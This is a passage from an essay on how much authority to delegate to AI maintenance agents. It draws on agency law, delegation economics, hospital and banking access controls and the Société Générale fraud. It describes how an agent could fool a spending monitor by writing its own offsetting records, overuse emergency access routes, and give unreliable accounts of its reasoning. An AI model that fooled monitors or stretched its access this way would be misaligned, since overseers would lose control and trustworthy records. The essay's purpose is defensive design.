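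Funding a named campaign is much better evidence of approval than silence. But refusing money to troops already in combat is politically harder than declining to authorise the campaign beforehand, so a vote for funding doesn't show that Congress would have agreed in advance. The defenders argue persuasively that Congress shares responsibility for the wider war, but that doesn't show that the 2001 text covered it. Likewise, the maintenance agent should not treat a paid invoice as permission for the next purchase.

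Bomboy (2026) reports in *Looking Back* that the authorisation was still in force in September 2026. Goldsmith considers it less important than it was, partly because some terrorist threats have faded and because presidents now take a broader view of their constitutional powers.

### The repeal of the 2002 Iraq authorisation

A separate authorisation from 2002 allowed force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". According to Lawfare, most accounts hold that Congress meant a war with Saddam Hussein's regime. That regime fell in 2003, but the authorisation then served as a legal basis for the occupation. Crisis Group's *Putting AUMF Repeal Into Context* (2021) notes that the Obama administration later cited it as a secondary basis for fighting the Islamic State. The Trump administration cited it for the 2020 strike on the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

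Under agency law, the fall of the regime might well have ended such a grant, but a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. The House voted for repeal several times, and the Senate passed a repeal in 2023 that did not become law (Roll Call, *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*, 2025). Both chambers then put the repeal into the annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act also repealed the 1991 Gulf War authorisation but did not change the 2001 authorisation.

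The 2002 authorisation had no end date and lasted 23 years because Congress could not complete a repeal. With an end date, it would have expired unless Congress voted to renew it. But a justified operation could then lose its authority because legislators failed to agree in time. The case for an expiry date is stronger for the maintenance agent, because a lapsed ticket usually takes up only a few minutes of an engineer's time.

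### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to act under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under common law, although some scholars disagree. It suggests that the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as systems become more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends treating the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, instead of applying it directly.

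Whether an AI system can be a legal agent matters to third parties who deal with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals trying to escape liability often argue that no agency relationship existed. If AI systems can never be legal agents, a company could always make that argument, and the analysis service would need some other legal basis for claiming its $30.

People know before they act that they can lose their jobs or have to pay damages if they exceed their authority, and soldiers know they can face a court martial. The maintenance agent has no salary or savings to lose, and closing its account compensates nobody, so access checks have to prevent more of the harm in advance. However, the company can stop the agent in seconds, and in this respect it has more control than many human principals. Congress, for example, took years to withdraw an authorisation from the president.

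Actual authority also depends on what the agent believed. To find out what a human agent believed, a court can question the agent, compare the answers with other evidence and punish lies. An engineer can ask a model why it edited config.py, but the answer may not describe what led to the edit. The reasoning a model writes while it works can be unreliable too, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

The company should therefore keep a record of everything the agent had read when it acted, including the ticket, the limits and any approvals. An investigator can then judge what a reasonable reader would have understood, even if nobody can establish what the model believed. Unlike a court questioning a human witness, the investigator can also rerun the same model with one detail of the record changed, as Anthropic did after its incidents.

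## Delegation in organisations: theory and field evidence

Agency law can settle what the engineer's ticket covers, but not how much authority it should have granted. Economists have studied that choice since the 1970s, usually with a head office and a branch manager in mind. The manager knows local conditions better than the head office does, but may have slightly different goals.

### The best cap for a biased agent

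In Bengt Holmström's delegation problem, the principal can't pay the agent for good decisions or fine it for bad ones, and can only choose which actions to allow. The problem suits AI agents, which have no wages to adjust. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano published a solution to a standard version of it in 1991.

Suppose some faults are easier to repair with paid outside analysis. Depending on the fault, the right amount to spend is anything from $0 to $100, and every amount is equally likely. The agent can work out the right amount by examining the fault, but the engineer can't. Let θ be that amount in units of $100, so θ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent spends a, the company's loss is

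(a − θ)²,

so an error of $20 costs four times as much as an error of $10. The agent would like to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. A model could acquire such a bias if its training rewarded finished repairs and ignored what they cost.

If the engineer fixes one amount for every repair, the best choice is $50, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the engineer sets no limit, the agent always spends b too much, and the loss is b². With a cap c, the agent spends θ + b if that is below the cap and c if it isn't. It reaches the cap when θ is above c − b, so the average loss is

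L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the repairs in which the agent stays below the cap, and the second covers the rest. As c rises, L changes at the rate

b² − (1 − c)²,

which is negative below c = 1 − b and positive just above it. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, with an average loss of b² − 4b³/3. This holds for b up to one half, where the cap has come down to $50 and the agent always spends exactly that. With a larger bias, the engineer does best to fix the amount at $50.

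With a bias of $20, the best cap is $80. When the right amount for a repair is under $60, the agent spends $20 too much. When it is over $60, the agent spends $80, which ranges from $20 too much to $20 too little, so the errors average zero. With a higher cap, the agent would overspend on average in those repairs, and with a lower one it would underspend.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with one fixed amount |
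|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

No other set of permitted amounts does better under these assumptions. A minimum wouldn't help, because the agent already spends too much. Banning a range in the middle wouldn't help either. The agent would move to whichever end of the range was closer to what it wanted, so it would still overspend by b on average, and its errors would vary more.

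### What the cap implies for ceilings

The best cap is lower than the most the company would ever want to spend. With a bias of $20, the best cap is $80, even though one repair in five warrants spending more. A cap that never blocks legitimate work is therefore probably too high, at least for an agent with a noticeable bias.

The agent reaches the $80 cap in 40% of repairs, and in half of those the right amount is below $80. If it asked for more money every time it reached the cap, the engineer would learn from the request only that the right amount was above $60. The engineer would need other evidence about the fault to decide well.

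A cap reduces the loss by 27% when the agent's bias is $20, but only by about 7% when the bias is $5. If the bias is above about $29, setting a fixed amount works better than giving the agent no limit, even though the agent always knows the right amount.

The engineer may also misjudge the bias. If the engineer sets the cap at $80 and the supplier then switches to a model whose bias is $40, the average loss rises to 0.088, slightly more than with a fixed $50. This supports suspending a ticket when the model changes.

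The model suits money, time and similar quantities better than production data. Squared losses treat spending $20 too much and $20 too little as equally bad, which would be wrong for irreversible deletions. The model also assumes that the agent knows the right amount, which may not be true of an AI agent.

### When more discretion helped

In the model, the engineer can impose a limit without effort or expense. But in an organisation, limits usually require people to check requests, and these people can be slow or have aims of their own.

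Procurement officers buy supplies for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan, and a separate monitor must approve their purchases. In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the provincial government on an experiment with 600 officers. They shifted some authority from the monitors to the officers and separately introduced performance pay, to compare the effects of each.

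Giving the officers greater authority alone lowered the prices they paid by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect except where the monitor did not cause such delays.

Purchases became cheaper when the monitors, whose job was to protect public money, had less control. The part of this result that concerns delay should also apply to AI agents. If the maintenance agent has to wait until morning for permission to make a $10 purchase, the test server may sit idle all night, however honest or biased the agent is. The company could replace approvals for small purchases with a spending cap, which takes no time to apply.

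Other parts of the experiment's results may depend on human motives. An officer with more authority may try harder to find a good price, and one who expects an approval to arrive months late has little reason to shop around. It isn't clear that a model would put more effort into a task because it had been given more authority. The experiment also doesn't show that removing checks is safe when the agent reads text from strangers.

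Weaker evidence from Nigeria supports the same conclusion. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) combined a survey of management practices in civil service organisations with independent engineers' assessments of how fully those organisations had completed 4,700 public projects. Organisations that gave bureaucrats more autonomy completed more of their projects, whereas incentive and monitoring practices did not have the same positive association with completion.

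The draft of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* covers 63 organisations and reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy is associated with an 18% higher project completion rate. But autonomy was not randomly assigned. Well-run organisations may both finish their projects and trust their staff, and managers may watch more closely when a project is already in trouble. For AI agents, the study is mainly a reminder to count unfinished work as a drawback of control.

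### When managers overruled a test

Discretion had the opposite result in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire about skills, personality and work situations, rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers received the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred.

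The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which made it possible to compare people hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The typical worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training, so the longer stays were worth a good deal to the firms.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers went against the test. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and not the other, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens were passed over for the yellow, which makes two exceptions. The maximum is six, from hiring both yellows over all three greens, so the exception rate is one third.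 Dividing by the maximum avoids penalising a manager who had few green applicants to choose from.

The average exception rate was 22%. Managers with a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% less time, even after accounting for location, the local labour market and the mix of applicants. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test.

A manager might have good private reasons for an exception, such as an impressive interview. If so, the people hired as exceptions should do better than those the manager passed over. Some of those passed over were hired at the same place a month or more later, so the two groups could be compared. Green applicants who were first passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. They also stayed 4% longer than yellow applicants, but that estimate is uncertain.

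Managers might also have chosen workers who would leave sooner but work faster. However, output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of the hires, did not rise with the exception rate.

The study lacks data on job offers, which is an important gap because a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would appear to have made an exception. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The managers also weren't randomly assigned different amounts of discretion.

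In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager may go against the test because they prefer certain people or because they make a mistake, such as trusting an interview too much. Both lead to worse hires, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on human motives. An AI agent with no interest in the outcome can still be overconfident in its reading of a bug report, and so can the engineer who approves its requests.

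The company may still have reason to allow exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that some managers have valuable information and that discretion may be more useful in skilled work with complex tasks, which software repair is. They add that limiting discretion could demoralise managers, a concern that applies to the engineers but not to the agent.

In theoretical work by Frankel, the best policy under some conditions is to cap the number of exceptions each manager may make. A manager with a small allowance has to save it for the strongest cases. The maintenance company could give each engineer a monthly allowance of waivers for minor limits and refer any further requests to someone else. For an agent, the harness would have to enforce the allowance.

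The company could also use this method by recording each time an engineer overrides a refusal by the automated checker, then comparing repairs on similar tickets by engineers who override often and engineers who rarely do. If the frequent overriders' repairs cause more damage, the company should limit overrides. If their repairs are quicker and cause no more damage, the checker is probably too strict.

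### Orders that end by themselves

Hospitals have tested automatic expiry on urinary catheters. A doctor orders a catheter for a good reason, but it stays in after the reason has passed because nobody decides to remove it. The longer it stays in, the higher the risk of infection.

Three hospitals in Ontario ran a randomised trial with 692 patients who had received a catheter within the previous 48 hours. One group received usual care, in which the catheter stayed in until someone decided to remove it. The other group had a removal order written in advance, which took effect once the patient no longer met any of the accepted reasons for having a catheter.

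| Result | Stop order | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Days of unnecessary use | 1.69 fewer | |
| Total days of use | 1.34 fewer | |
| Patients with an infection | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Patients who needed a new catheter | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Both reductions in time were clear, but the differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The figures for new catheters are compatible with anything from about 28% fewer reinsertions to twice as many, so the trial doesn't rule out that stop orders sometimes cause catheters to be removed too early. The infection result is also less reliable than the rest because infection data were available for fewer than 80% of the patients, according to an editor's note in *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*.

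A review by Jennifer Meddings and colleagues was more favourable. It combined 14 studies of stop orders and of reminders to staff, and found 52% fewer infections and 37% less time with a catheter, according to HCPLive's *Reminder systems can reduce catheter associated UTIs*. Because the review pooled the two methods, these figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to expiry alone. Columbia University's *Clinical decision support to reduce catheter associated urinary tract infections* describes another randomised trial, now complete, that compared a 48-hour stop order with no decision support and measured infections and time with a catheter.

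One large hospital made expiry standard for catheter orders before the question about infections was settled. NewYork-Presbyterian/Columbia's *Executing Strategic Change* describes how, from April 2023, orders for short-term catheters expired after two days and doctors could no longer change that period. Orders for long-term catheters, which previously had no time limit, expired after three days.

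The hospital already required doctors to assess daily, and nurses every shift, whether a catheter was still necessary. Its own analysis found that staff sometimes completed these reviews without thinking critically. Repeated confirmation had become a formality, much as it does with approval prompts. An expiring order makes stopping the default when nobody pays attention, because continuing requires a decision.

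The hospital measured infections with a ratio of actual to predicted cases. It reported a fall from 1.05 in 2022 to 1.03 in the first ten months of 2023 and called this a major milestone, although the target was 0.69. Its project plan gives 1.02 for the same ten months of 2022, so the ratio did not improve between comparable periods. The hospital also changed other procedures that year, so the effect of expiry cannot be isolated.

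These results carry over to AI agents better than most because they concern forgetting rather than motives. An engineer can go home without closing a ticket, just as a doctor can move on to other patients and forget a catheter. Expiry is easier to enforce in software, because a service can reject an expired credential automatically, while a nurse still has to remove the catheter.

However, reducing leftover access does not necessarily reduce harm. The Ontario trial found a clear reduction in unnecessary days but no clear reduction in infections. The maintenance company should therefore count incidents and interrupted repairs separately from hours of unused access.

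The hospital's software also alerts nurses when there is an active order with no documented catheter, or a documented catheter with no active order. The company could compare its ticket system with its services in the same way. A working credential with no open ticket is the more dangerous mismatch, but an open ticket whose credential has stopped working also needs attention.

### Emergency access that becomes routine

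Hospitals also need exceptions to their access rules. A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to grant access to the patient's record. Many systems therefore let staff open records they normally couldn't access, provided someone can review the access afterwards.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exception-based access to records. They concluded that staff used it so often and so widely that it had become an ordinary way of opening a record rather than an exception.

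This weakens the protection because staff no longer have to think of the access as unusual, and because an improper use is harder to find among so many proper ones. A reviewer can ask each person why they opened a record this way if ten people a day do it, but if a thousand do, the reviewer can check only a sample or whatever an automated search picks out.

Rostad and Edsberg describe the mechanism as a response to needs that don't follow the expected patterns, so it would be a mistake to blame dishonest or lazy staff. When such needs arise every day, the normal rules describe the work badly. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* similarly criticises the research for producing many models of access control for hospitals but little published work on what hospitals require.

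Norwegian guidance offers a closer fit. According to *Fact sheet 14*, access to a record can depend on a decision to provide care to that patient, and not on the employee's role alone. A ward nurse would then have access to the records of patients being treated there without needing an exception for each, but not to other patients' records. This resembles a task grant, with the decision to treat in place of the ticket.

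The company should expect the same drift if it lets its agent or its engineers bypass a limit in an emergency. Because the drift comes from a mismatch between the rules and the work, it would affect even an agent that has no wish to snoop. An agent could also make it worse, because once it learns that the emergency route always works, it may use that route whenever the ordinary one returns an error. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models readily turned to more powerful tools after temporary failures.

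Some controls on emergency access rely on human motives. A nurse who opens a neighbour's medical record knows that a supervisor may ask about it and that the answer could end their career. A later review deters an agent much less. The company can still use the review to find damage and improve its rules, but it should also restrict what the agent can do through the emergency route. For example, it could let the agent read one more log and alert the engineer on call, but never delete a table. If the agent uses the route more than a few times a month for the same purpose, the company should change the ordinary grant or fix whatever keeps causing the emergency.

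### Access rights that accumulate in banks

The problem of leftover access is much larger at big financial firms. In field research at retail and investment banks with thousands of employees, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues (*Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, 2008) found that the firms had trouble giving workers the information they needed without also exposing data they didn't need.

Sinclair and colleagues studied two processes that are supposed to prevent excess access. In role lifecycle management, a firm defines the access that goes with a job and updates it as the job changes. In an entitlement review, someone checks the access employees already have and confirms or removes it.

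Both are hard to do well when people change jobs gradually. Suppose an analyst moves to a new trading desk but spends two months finishing work for the old one, and so needs both sets of access. After that, no one has to remove the old set. Leaving it in place doesn't interrupt anyone's work, whereas removing it too soon brings a complaint from the analyst the same morning. In a firm where employees report to several managers, each manager may also recognise only part of an employee's access list and confirm the rest to be safe.

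People may also hold on to access because asking for it again is tedious, or because it gives them some importance in the firm. The maintenance agent has no such motives, but saved approvals can let it keep access too.

The agent's access is easier to manage in one respect, because the company can issue a separate credential for each ticket and cancel it when the work is done. A bank can't give an employee a new identity for every piece of work. At the end of the year, the company then has only the few standing permissions to review. If it gives all its agents one shared account, however, the review becomes difficult again because the company can no longer tell which task justified which permission.

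### Limits and access at Société Générale

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion from unauthorised trading by one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. He had built up positions worth about €50 billion, more than the bank's stock market value.

The bank's main limits applied to net positions, meaning purchases minus sales. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones, so the records showed a small net position while his real exposure grew. The limits worked as designed, but they relied on false information that he had supplied.

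The same thing can happen with an AI agent's monitor if the agent can write the records that the monitor reads. A company that limits its agent to $200 a day should take the spending total from the payment service, not from the agent's expense notes. It should also count refunds and cancelled orders separately, because otherwise the agent could offset a real purchase with a promised refund that never arrives.

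The bank's internal inquiry found that Kerviel's trading had set off dozens of alerts. Staff had often carried out the required checks but accepted his explanations without pursuing them further. France's banking regulator fined the bank €4 million for serious weaknesses in its controls. More alerts would probably not have helped much, since nobody had both the duty and the inclination to investigate the existing ones. For the maintenance agent, an alert about an unexplained payment should stop further payments until a person has checked that payment against the payment service's records, whatever explanation the agent gives.

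Kerviel's motives were human, and some remedies for rogue trading work only on people. A bank can change how it pays traders, or make them take holidays so that a colleague has to manage their positions. Neither affects an AI agent directly, although having a second agent or a person take over a task from the records alone might also expose discrepancies.

Before he became a trader, Jérôme Kerviel had worked in Société Générale's middle office, which processes and checks trades. He knew when the checks would take place and could cancel or replace a fictitious trade beforehand. The French finance minister's report on the affair recommended better protection of computer access codes and closer attention to total positions and cancelled trades. But even perfect control of access codes would not have removed what he had learned in the middle office. With an AI agent, the company can start the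 next task in a new session that contains nothing from the last one. It should do so after any task in which the agent has helped to test or repair the system that monitors it, and should keep that system's rules out of the memory that agents share.
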